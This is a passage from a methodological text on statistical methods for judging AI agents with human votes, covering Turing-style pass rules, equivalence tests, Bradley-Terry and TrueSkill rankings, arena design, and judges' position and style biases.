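| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | 95% interval for the median | Result |
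|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 | fails |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 | fails |
| New agent (reward-shaping) | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.50 | passes |

An explicit rule is an improvement, and this one correctly treats the judge as the unit of analysis. The two failures are convincing, but the pass is much harder to interpret, because an interval that includes 0.5 shows only that the study did not detect a difference.

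The interval from 0.50 to 0.50 comes from using the median of scores that move in steps of a sixth, and does not mean the estimate is perfectly precise. Suppose 28 of the 92 judges score below three out of six, 36 score exactly three and 28 score above. The median of practically every bootstrap sample will be three, so the interval has no width. It would stay that way even if the judges above three were much more accurate. For example, suppose 24 judges score two, 32 score three, 14 score four and 22 score six. The median, the middle half and the interval all match the published figures for the new agent, yet these judges pick the human in 60% of pairs. That pattern is contrived, and the real average was probably closer to 50%, but the published summary does not rule it out.

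Milani and colleagues repeated the analysis with random sets of 50 of the 92 judges, as many as the other agents had, and the interval ran on average from 0.44 to 0.63. Each judge's score is a multiple of one sixth, so the median can only be a sixth or halfway between two. An average upper end of 0.63 therefore means that the interval often reached 0.67 or higher, so the data were often compatible with a typical judge who picks the human in four pairs out of six.

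The next table shows the approximate chance that an agent passes even though judges can tell it from a person. These figures hold if judgments are independent and all judges are equally accurate. The last column shows the chance when a binomial test of all the judgments together is used instead of the median.

| Judges, with six pairs each | Median rule, if judges pick the human 60% of the time | Median rule, if 65% | Test of all judgments, if 60% |
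|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 60% | 46% |
| 50 | 89% | 40% | 7% |
| 92 | 82% | 14% | under 1% |

An agent that judges recognise 65% of the time is much more likely to pass with 20 judges than with 92, so the rule is easier to pass in a small study. If judges recognise the agent 60% of the time, adding more judges hardly improves the median rule, because the median judge's score is still uncertain by one pair even with 92 judges. Testing the overall recognition rate would have made much better use of the same judgments.

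The new agent's advantage over the older ones doesn't depend on this rule, since the interquartile ranges for the two groups of judges barely overlap.

#### Other studies with the same rule

In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A system passed if judges picked it as the person no less often than chance would allow. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this means confirming a null hypothesis. As a safeguard, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which judges took for the person in only 23% of games. This shows that the judges were not all guessing, but it does not show that they were unable to tell the better systems from people.

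LLaMa 3.1, instructed to play a particular kind of young person, passed among undergraduates after judges chose it over the real person in 49 of 108 games (45%). The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so judges might pick the real person as often as 64% of the time. GPT-4.5 without such instructions passed among Prolific participants with 32 of 76 games (42%). The result for GPT-4.5 with the instructions is far stronger. Judges chose it in 73% of games, so its pass can't be explained by a lack of data. But it would fail the rule of Milani and colleagues, which requires judges to be close to chance in both directions.

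*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a preregistered Turing test in Finnish. The judges' final verdict was right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Among the decided games, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 34% to 69%.

### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the whole population, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. A test can show that the difference is too small to matter, if the researcher first defines how small that is. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends that psychologists do this by setting a lower and an upper bound and running two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower bound, and the other tests the null hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound. Rejecting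 both shows that the true difference lies between the bounds.

A navigation study could do this as follows:

1. Before collecting data, decide that judges cannot usefully tell the agent from a person if they pick the human in between 40% and 60% of pairs.
2. Calculate the share of all judgments in which judges picked the human.
3. Find a 90% interval for that share by resampling whole judges. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.
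4. Conclude that the agent is equivalent to a person, within this margin, only if the whole interval lies between 40% and 60%.

A small study can no longer pass just because it has too little data to show a difference. Suppose clustering halves the effective number of judgments. With ten judges and six pairs each, the 90% interval extends about 15 points either way, so the agent fails even if judges pick the human half the time. With 92 judges, it extends about five points, and the agent passes if judges pick the human between about 45% and 55% of the time. If judges truly cannot tell the difference, the study needs about 214 independent judgments for an 80% chance of passing, or 72 judges at that level of clustering. Milani and colleagues therefore had enough judges for this test, but too few pairs.

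Choosing the margin is the hard part. For back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, based on the change at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Game designers could look for a similar threshold, such as the accuracy at which players start to complain that a character moves like a machine. Without one, a margin of ten points is a judgment call, but stating it in advance lets readers criticize it and keeps the researcher from seeing the interval first and then picking a margin that makes the agent pass.

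*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, reports the smallest margin its data support instead of using a fixed one. For a share, this is the distance from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games would support a margin of about 12.5 points, which is more informative than the word "passed". The paper had more than 11,000 trials, so even a trivial difference from chance would be statistically significant, and an ordinary test could not have shown whether the difference mattered.

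In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalence test on an agent that imitates students learning to program. Seventy-one people looked at 852 recordings of code being written, one at a time, and said whether each came from a student or an AI. They were right 52.8% of the time. The researchers measured sensitivity with *d′*, which is 0 when people cannot distinguish the two at all and doesn't depend on a general tendency to answer "student". They counted any *d′* between −0.3 and 0.3 as equivalent to 0; for an unbiased judge, 0.3 corresponds to about 56% accuracy. The measured *d′* was 0.15, and the p-value for equivalence was 0.038.

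Passing the equivalence test is better evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference, but the agent passed narrowly. The standard error seems to treat all 852 answers as independent, though each person gave 12. If clustering made the true standard error 9% larger, the test's p-value would rise above 0.05. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.053 for the difference from chance and cites it as evidence that the recordings are hard to tell apart. That p-value is one-sided (the two-sided value is about 0.11), and an almost significant difference is weak evidence of similarity, so the conclusion depends on the equivalence test.

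An equivalence test is the wrong choice when exceeding the standard is welcome, because it can fail an agent for being better. A non-inferiority test requires only that the agent is not much worse. In one simulation in *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, a model that was better than the humans passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time and the equivalence test 3.0% of the time. The equivalence test also needed substantially more items. A designer who wants a convincing game character can use a non-inferiority test. A researcher who wants to simulate real players needs an equivalence test, because an agent that looks more human than the players do is also a poor copy of them.

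### Effect sizes and what to report

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, used a p-value to measure how similar Devlin and colleagues' agents were to human players, although a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. They compared short stretches of movement instead of asking judges. At one setting of the test's sensitivity, the p-value was about 20% for the hybrid agent, 9% for the symbolic agent and 90% for two random halves of the human data. At a stricter setting, the same data gave 1.7%, 0.4% and 51%. The order stayed the same, and it matched how judges ranked the two agents in side-by-side comparisons. But the values depend on the setting the analyst chooses, so they can't show how human-like an agent is. They also differ from ordinary p-values, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when two groups are identical. In that case,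 the p-value from this test settles near a number fixed by the sensitivity setting.

The win rate is the natural effect size for comparing two agents because it is easy to understand. For two groups of judges, *U* divided by the number of pairings gives the chance that a judge from one group scores higher than a judge from the other. Either figure needs an interval that accounts for the clustering. In the worked example, a report could read: "Ten judges each compared the same six pairs and chose A in 41 of 60 judgments (68%; 95% bootstrap interval, resampling judges, 57% to 80%; exact two-sided signed-rank test on judges, p = 0.039). Judges could not answer 'draw'."

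To let readers check the result, the report should also give the number of tests in the family and the correction for multiple testing, the number of draws and how the analysis treated them, and any equivalence margin with the date the researchers set it. Naming the software and its version also helps, since a default setting can halve a p-value. The most useful addition is a public file with one row per judgment, listing the judge, the pair, which agent was on the left and the answer. Anyone could then rerun the test with a different unit of analysis or a different treatment of draws, and could resolve a mismatch between a p-value and its test statistic in minutes.

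## Ranking many agents from pairwise votes

An agent's raw win rate depends on its opponents as well as on its quality. Suppose judges compare three agents 157 times, without draws:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 30, B wins 20 |
| A against C | A wins 6, C wins 1 |
| B against C | B wins 80, C wins 20 |

A beats B more often than B beats A, and A also does better than B against C. B still has the higher overall win rate, with 100 wins in 150 comparisons (67%) to A's 36 in 57 (63%), but only because two thirds of B's comparisons were against C, the weakest agent.

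Comparing every pair equally often would avoid this, but the 17 players in BASALT 2022 form 136 pairs, and public arenas add new agents while people are still voting. Researchers therefore usually fit a model that accounts for each opponent's strength.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A's odds against B are 30 to 20, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 4. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 4, or 6.

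To turn this into a ranking, pick any agent as a reference and define each agent's strength *s* as its odds against that reference. A's odds against B are then *s*(A)/*s*(B), which gives

P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B))),

where θ is the natural logarithm of *s*. The chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the two values of θ. Adding the same amount to every θ changes nothing, so a strength means something only in relation to the other agents.

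The example fits the model perfectly, with strengths of 6, 4 and 1. Real votes don't, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. At those strengths, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. One way to find them is to set every strength to 1 and then repeatedly replace each agent's strength with

wins / Σ (*n* / (own strength + opponent's strength)),

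where the sum runs over the agent's opponents and *n* is the number of comparisons with each. A's first new value is 36 / (50/2 + 7/2), or 1.26. The table shows the results, rescaled so that C is always 1.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Limit | 6 | 4 | 1 |

B leads after one step because the formula first treats all opponents as equal. Once C's strength falls, B's many wins over C count for less, and A moves ahead.

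Leaderboards often convert θ to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. On this scale, A leads B by 70 points and C by 311. Bai and colleagues instead report the win rate that the model predicts against an average opponent, which is 73% for A, 60% for B and 17% for C. In their arena for browser games, GPT-6 Astra had a raw win rate of 66.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol had 62.8%, but their adjusted rates were almost identical, at 69.2% and 69.1%. The adjustment widened GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 from 3 percentage points to 10.

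### When the votes determine a ranking

A fit exists only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every agent to every other, a condition that Kovuru and Jannu credit to L. R. Ford's 1957 work. If C had lost all 107 of its comparisons, lowering its strength would always make the votes more probable, so the estimate would keep falling towards zero. The same happens when a group of agents never loses to the rest. If two groups are never compared with each other, the votes contain no information about their relative strength. Counting a draw as half a win for each side links the two agents in both directions.

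New leaderboards often fail this condition, so their software adds a small penalty for extreme strength estimates. The fit then always produces a number, but the penalty may affect that number more than the votes do. If an agent wins all ten comparisons with its only opponent, the penalty in CoArena, Kovuru and Jannu's design for an arena of computer-use agents, would give it a lead of about 1,360 Elo points. The penalty that Sun and colleagues use for data-analysis agents in DSArena would give it a lead of about 460 points. Kovuru and Jannu therefore withhold an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 rated comparisons.

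### TrueSkill

The BASALT organisers used TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for rating players of online games. This Bayesian method gives each agent a starting mean (the best estimate of its skill) and standard deviation (how uncertain that estimate is), then updates both after every result.

TrueSkill assumes that an agent's performance in one comparison is its skill plus random variation from a normal distribution. The better performance wins, unless the two are within a set margin, in which case the result is a draw. After a win, the mean of the winner's skill estimate rises, the loser's falls, and the standard deviations of both estimates shrink. The changes are larger when the result is surprising or the agent's skill is uncertain.

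With the usual settings, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If draws are impossible and one new agent beats another, their means become 29.2 and 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. If a well-tested agent with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1 beats a new one, the new agent's mean falls by 5.4, but the winner's rises by less than 0.1.

Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo because it tracks uncertainty and can handle comparisons of more than two agents. BASALT's judges only compared two at a time, and a Bradley-Terry fit with confidence intervals also shows uncertainty. TrueSkill's usual one-by-one updates make the result depend slightly on the order of the votes. That suits human players, who improve over time, but the recordings in BASALT never changed. The standard deviations are probably also too small, because TrueSkill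 treats all judgments as independent even though a few workers made many of them.

### BASALT's ranking and its anchors

For each judgment in BASALT 2022, the website picked a task at random, then chose the two agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings. This adaptive pairing requires fewer judgments because it avoids lopsided contests, which provide little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one agent wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.09 when one agent wins 90% of the time. Adaptive pairing saves fewer judgments when judges can answer "draw", since they do so more often in close contests. It also makes raw win rates even more misleading, because strong agents mostly meet other strong agents.

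The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale. For each task, they subtracted the average TrueSkill mean of all the players and divided by the standard deviation of those means. If that standard deviation was below 1, they divided by 1 instead, so that tiny differences on a task where everyone did equally badly would not look large. Milani and colleagues report these scores:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
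|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first prize) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

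(Their text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which matches neither the average nor the sum of its four scores.)

The humans, the baseline and the random agent are anchors, players whose level readers already roughly know. GoUp's average is 57% of the way from random play to the experts' average. By task, it is 72% of the way for the waterfall but only 39% for the animal pen. These percentages are positions on a scale, not shares of the work completed. The other eight teams in the published table scored between −0.15 and −0.38, close to the baseline that the organisers had given every entrant. Without the baseline's score, readers might assume that the eighth-placed team had improved on it. Both experts were authors of the dataset paper, so their scores show what players who know the rules well can do, and a typical player might score lower.

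Anchors can also connect separate rankings. In RSI Arena, where people vote on chat models that AI agents trained, Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting and included Nvidia's own version of the model in both. The rating of the model trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 1,095 to 1,061, but Nvidia's unchanged model fell further, from 1,094 to 1,054, so GPT-6 Astra's model had gained slightly on it. Both ratings fell because each round's scale centres on the average of the models in that round, and most of the other models had improved.

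### How arenas for agents count votes in 2026

The four arenas below all use the Bradley-Terry model but differ in almost everything else. CoArena's entries describe a published design, and the numbers in its paper are illustrative, not results.

| Arena | Answers besides A or B | How it chooses pairs | Weights on votes | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoArena, Kovuru and Jannu | draw, both unacceptable, abstain | favours new agents and close contests | lower for suspicious judges | allow for repeat voters |
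| DSArena, Sun and colleagues | none | the user picks one model, the site adds another | none | resample votes |
| 3D GameDev Arena, Bai and colleagues | draw, both bad, skip | random, with unequal chances | higher for rarely drawn pairings | none reported |
| RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues | draw, both bad | random at first, later favours close contests | none | resample votes |

#### Draws and "both bad" votes

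The three arenas that allow draws count each draw or "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, which pulls ratings together. In the earlier example of 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 draws, A leads by 70 Elo points if the draws count as half-wins and by 191 if the researcher drops them. Other versions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate how readily judges call a draw, and Kovuru and Jannu consider these appropriate when draws are frequent. Draws were clearly frequent in BASALT, at rates of 28% to 44%.

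Counting "both bad" votes as half-wins can raise a weak agent's score. Suppose 20 more judges compare A and C in the opening example and all answer "both bad". A's share of its comparisons with C falls from 6 of 7 (86%) to 16 of 27 (59%), although none of the new judges preferred C. In RSI Arena's first round, 129 of the 1,291 accepted votes were "both bad" and another 159 were draws. It seems better to leave "both bad" votes out of the ranking and report separately how often each agent receives them.

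#### Weights for uneven pairing

Bai and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that their software would draw that type of pairing, so a vote on a pairing drawn 10% of the time counts three times as much as one drawn 30% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, it already accounts for the opponent, so unequal weights only make the estimates noisier. If the model is wrong, different pairings can imply different strengths for the same agent. The fitted strengths are then a compromise, and the weights stop the most frequent pairings from dominating it.

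CoArena gives less weight to votes from a judge who picks the left side too often or votes faster than anyone could read both results, down to a tenth of a normal vote. It excludes votes from judges who fail gold questions.

#### Intervals that allow for repeat voters

To allow for people who vote many times, Kovuru and Jannu add up how far each judge's votes differ from the model's predictions, then base the uncertainty on how much these totals vary between judges. A judge who favours agent A every time has a large total, which widens A's interval. The method needs more judges than agents, so CoArena would publish no intervals if three people had cast all the votes on five agents.

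DSArena and RSI Arena resample individual votes, which treats votes by the same person as independent. This probably doesn't affect who ranks first on DSArena. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with an interval from 73 to 196. Clustering would have to widen that interval about 2.2 times for it to reach zero, which requires a design effect (the factor by which clustering increases the variance) of 4.8. The 779 users cast an average of 2.6 votes each, so if they voted about equally often, the design effect could not exceed 2.6. A few very active users could push it higher. Smaller gaps further down the leaderboard are less secure.

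An agent's rank needs its own interval, separate from the one for its rating. CoArena's design calculates the rank interval by drawing a random rating for each agent from its estimated distribution, sorting the agents by rating, and repeating this 2,000 times. In Kovuru and Jannu's illustration with 211 votes on five agents, the top agent came first in 97.3% of draws, so its published rank would be "1 to 2".

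### Is there only one scale?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each agent has a single strength across all judges and tasks. BASALT's scores cast doubt on that assumption, since UniTeam did better than GoUp at finding caves and worse at everything else. Sun and colleagues refitted DSArena's ranking using only the votes for which users gave a particular reason. GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes for the more accurate analysis, Claude Opus 5 among votes for the more complete one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among votes for better code. Some of these differences may be chance, because the subsets are smaller and users chose which reasons to tick, but an overall rank clearly combines several qualities.

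Researchers can test the assumption by comparing each pair's observed win rate with the ranking model's prediction. DSArena's 12 models form 66 pairs, but the ranking model has only 11 strengths to adjust, so most pairs could reveal a poor fit. Fitting the ranking separately for each task or group of judges shows where differences between predicted and observed win rates come from.

#### Cycles

In the worst case, no ranking fits the votes. Suppose three equal groups of judges compare village houses. One group cares most about looks and ranks the agents A, B, C. Another cares most about location and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about not harming the village and ranks them C, A, B. Every judge is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three agents the same strength, so it predicts 50% for every pair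 instead of the actual two thirds.

The model can also rank an agent second even if it beats every other agent head to head. Suppose judges compare each pair 100 times. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 90 to 10. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins, so B comes first with 135 and A second with 110. Without C, A would come first, so adding a weak agent can change the order of the top two. A company could exploit this by entering several weak versions of an agent that its own product beats easily.

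#### Maximal lotteries

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative from voting theory. A maximal lottery assigns each agent a probability, chosen so that an agent drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any single opponent. If one agent beats all the others, it gets 100%. In the cycle above, each agent gets a third. Adding copies of an agent only divides that agent's share, so it can't change the order of the others.

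Maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes, as Khalaf and colleagues show with an example of two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, which makes a cycle. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, the lottery gives model 1 a probability of 100%. If 49% are, it gives models 1 and 3 about 50% each, although English speakers prefer both other models to model 3.

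Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, with probabilities set to give the best possible result in the group where the lottery does worst. When they divided votes from a large chatbot leaderboard by language, Gemini 2.5 Pro had all the probability in the ordinary lottery, while four models shared it in the robust one.

A lottery is an awkward way to choose a winner, and most studies of agents have too few votes to confirm a cycle. Three equally good agents will appear to form one a quarter of the time by chance. But publishing the wins, losses and draws for every pair is easy, and it lets readers look for cycles and apply another method if they find one.

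### How few votes can change the top rank

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines whether removing a small share of the votes, such as 1%, can change the order of models in a Bradley-Terry ranking, and finds that removing very few is often enough. The method searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. It approximates the effect of removing them because refitting the Bradley-Terry model for every possible combination would take far too long.

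This test differs from statistical significance, which concerns random variation in all the votes. Suppose two agents meet 100,000 times and one leads by 620 votes, just enough for a p-value below 0.05. Removing 621 of the leader's wins, or 0.62% of the votes, reverses the order. With 1,000 votes, a barely significant lead is about 62 votes, so reversing the order requires removing about 6% of the votes. A large leaderboard can therefore have a statistically significant leader and still fail the 1% test.

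Votes also differ in their pull on an agent's rating, which is proportional to the difference between the result and the model's prediction. In the opening example, the model gives A an 86% chance of beating C, so A's one loss to C pulls its rating down six times as hard as each win over C pushes it up. Removing a few such upsets can change the ratings more than removing many ordinary wins.

The test shows that a few careless or dishonest votes could decide a close first place. It doesn't show that the removed votes were wrong, or that anyone would have a reason to remove exactly those. A researcher can learn more by removing all the votes from one judge or one task at a time, because real faults tend to affect many votes together. In BASALT 2022, UniTeam took the second prize of $4,000 and voggite the third prize of $3,000. Without the cave task, voggite's average would have been 0.02 and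 UniTeam's −0.01, so the two teams would have swapped prizes.

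## What sways judges besides quality

A ranking can fit the votes well and still depend on something other than the quality the researcher asked about. Judges respond to what they saw earlier in the session, which side an output is on, how polished it looks, and their own ideas about how machines behave. Screening judges and collecting more votes do not remove these effects.

### What else the judge has seen

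A judge's choice between two agents can depend on the other pairs in the session. For the 2021 navigation work, Devlin and colleagues ran two studies with 30 judges each. Each judge saw ten pairs of videos, six comparing a human player with an agent and four comparing the hybrid agent with the symbolic one. In the study that compared the human with the hybrid agent, judges chose the hybrid over the symbolic agent in 78% of direct comparisons. In the study that compared the human with the symbolic agent, they chose the hybrid in only 62%.

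Devlin and colleagues suggest two possible causes: anchoring, in which early examples set the standard for later ones, and exposure, in which familiarity changes how something looks. They say such an effect would be a finding in itself, because it would mean human-likeness depends on context. The direction of the gap fits exposure. Judges saw one agent in ten pairs and the other in four, and each agent did better in the study where judges saw it more. If judges had learned from the human videos to notice an agent's mechanical habits, the agent they saw more often should have done worse.

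The evidence for this gap is borderline. The p-value recalculated from the Mann-Whitney statistic was slightly above 0.05, while the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 30 points. Differences between the videos might also explain the gap. Devlin and colleagues think this is unlikely because they matched the characteristics of the agents' videos across the two studies, but matched videos can still differ, and there were only four pairs. If the two studies used different videos, and win rates varied between pairs as much as in the earlier examples (a variance of 0.02), the choice of videos alone would give the gap a standard error of 10 points.

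The order of the pairs offers a better test. Each judge saw the ten pairs in random order, so some made a direct comparison before seeing any human. If context causes the gap, the gap should be close to zero in those early comparisons and grow later in the session.

Arena, a larger source of votes, has found a different kind of context effect. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Users may have grown used to that organisation's style. The model may also have continued the earlier model's work more smoothly, which would be a real advantage in that conversation, though not in others. Arena now includes a term for this advantage in its Bradley-Terry fit.

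The surest remedy is to show each judge only the comparison of interest, or to show it first. If judges must see several kinds of pair, each agent should appear equally often. To measure the effect of context, a researcher can randomly assign judges to different contexts and show all of them the same clips for the main comparison.

### Left or right, first or second

A judge who sees little difference between two outputs may choose the one they watched first, the one they remember best, or the one with the nearest button. Among human judges, the average effect is often too small to detect. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of them, and the sample was large enough to detect a bias of even half a percentage point. They add that this even split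 is consistent with the balanced construction of the released data. If preparing the data involved reshuffling the labels, the figure could not reveal a bias.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people also chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly half the time. Three AI judges favoured the second answer, and one of them chose it more than 60% of the time. But in the votes that Arena collected from one-to-one chats, human users favoured the model on the left, perhaps because they gave less thought to a comparison they hadn't asked for.

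If options always appear in the same order, researchers can't tell whether judges chose one for its position or its quality. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which the correct answer was always listed first on one set of difficult science questions. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on those questions and 20.9% of the time on other tests, where the order was random. The paper treats the difference as a sign of position bias, but people who knew the answer would also have chosen the first option.

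To test for a position effect, a researcher can compare an agent's win rate on each side. Suppose agent A wins 70% of judgments when on the left and 50% when on the right. The average, 60%, is A's win rate with position balanced out, and half the difference, 10 points, is the advantage of being on the left. *AgentLens* applies the same idea to scores from AI judges. If *s* is the score in favour of the agent listed first, then (*s*(A,B) − *s*(B,A))/2 is the difference between the agents, and (*s*(A,B) + *s*(B,A))/2 is the effect of the order.

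An overall count of left clicks can miss side bias, because judges who always click left cancel out judges who always click right. Counting each judge's left and right clicks separately can reveal it. If software randomises the sides separately for every judge and pair, a judge with no side bias has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the same side in all six pairs. About three of 92 judges would do so by luck, so ten would be a warning.

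A habit of choosing by position can also hide a preference between texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines choices AI models made between texts shown in both orders, and notes that a model that always picks the first text will pick each text half the time, whatever the texts are. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time when order didn't decide its choice, but only 63% of the time overall. Islam and Song found that weaker AI judges of answers to video questions reversed about half their verdicts when the answers swapped sides. A person shown both orders would remember the pair, so researchers should show the two orders to different people.

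### Length, formatting and visual polish

Randomising the sides cancels a position effect because each agent appears on the favoured side half the time. It doesn't cancel judges' preference for polish, because a polished agent has that advantage on either side. Suppose A would win 60% of judgments on quality alone. If being on the left adds 10 points, A wins 70% on the left and 50% on the right, so the average is still 60%. If A's polish adds 10 points instead, A wins 70% on both sides, so the average stays at 70% even with randomisation.

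Polish can influence judges because it is easy to see, while checking the content takes time. It can also be part of quality, since headings make a long report easier to use and a longer answer may be more complete. Most measurements of its effect come from studies of chatbots. In RSI Arena, which compares chat models trained by AI agents, Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share was 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

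Better models may also write more, so those percentages don't isolate the effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues separated the effects of style and model strength by estimating them together. They measured the difference in style between two answers in standard deviations across pairs. Before they accounted for which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning. Afterwards the figure was 11%, which turns an even match into a win rate of about 52.6%. The corresponding figures were 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Readability, by standard measures, made little difference.

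The effect also varied with the situation. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when voters had seen one exchange and by 3.1% when they had seen several. Voters who see more exchanges may rely less on appearance, but voters chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Extra length was associated with a much larger advantage among short answers than among long ones. More bold text was associated with winning in most kinds of task but not in translation, where it has little use.

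Presentation can also sway judges who compare agents. One of two equally good analyses may have better charts, or two videos may differ in length or picture quality. Researchers can sometimes remove such differences by displaying everything the same way. In *A Turing Test for Crowds*, a study of crowd movement, Webster and Amos (2019) drew every person in both the real and the simulated crowds as a circle with an arrow. This works when judges are asked about movement, but not when they are asked whether a house looks good, because it would hide what they are judging.

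Another method is to vary the polish at random while keeping the content the same. Half the judges could see an agent's report with its formatting and half as plain text. The difference between the two win rates is then the effect of formatting, whatever the agent's quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas run such experiments.

### How arenas adjust for style

Public arenas mostly use statistics instead of experiments. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model. For a single feature, the log odds that A beats B become

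θ(A) − θ(B) + γ*z*,

where θ is a model's strength, *z* is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and γ is how much that difference matters to voters. Software estimates the strengths and γ together from the votes. The new strengths are meant to show how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for both answers. An answer of 520 tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less) therefore counts as only 0.02 longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens counts as 0.33 longer than one of 20. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The table gives Huang and colleagues' estimates of γ from their two rounds of votes, beside those that Arena published in 2024.

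| Feature | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A length coefficient of 0.39 means that one standard deviation of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5, which is equivalent to 68 Elo points. The effect of style evidently differs between groups of voters and sets of models, so a researcher can't use another arena's estimates. Estimating the effect takes many votes. With 795 usable votes, the first RSI Arena round produced a 95% interval for length of −0.04 to 0.37, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain.

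The method also depends on each agent's style varying from one output to the next. If agent A always writes reports twice as long as agent B's, the votes can't show whether people prefer A or prefer long reports. An agent that always moves its camera smoothly poses the same problem in a video study.

Some arenas adjust for more than layout. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Waiting could matter a good deal if judges watch agents work, since agents may take minutes or hours. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, judges see replays, and only after both runs have finished.

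#### Is the adjusted ranking more accurate?

Adjusting for influences other than quality can change a ranking considerably. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on its own adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

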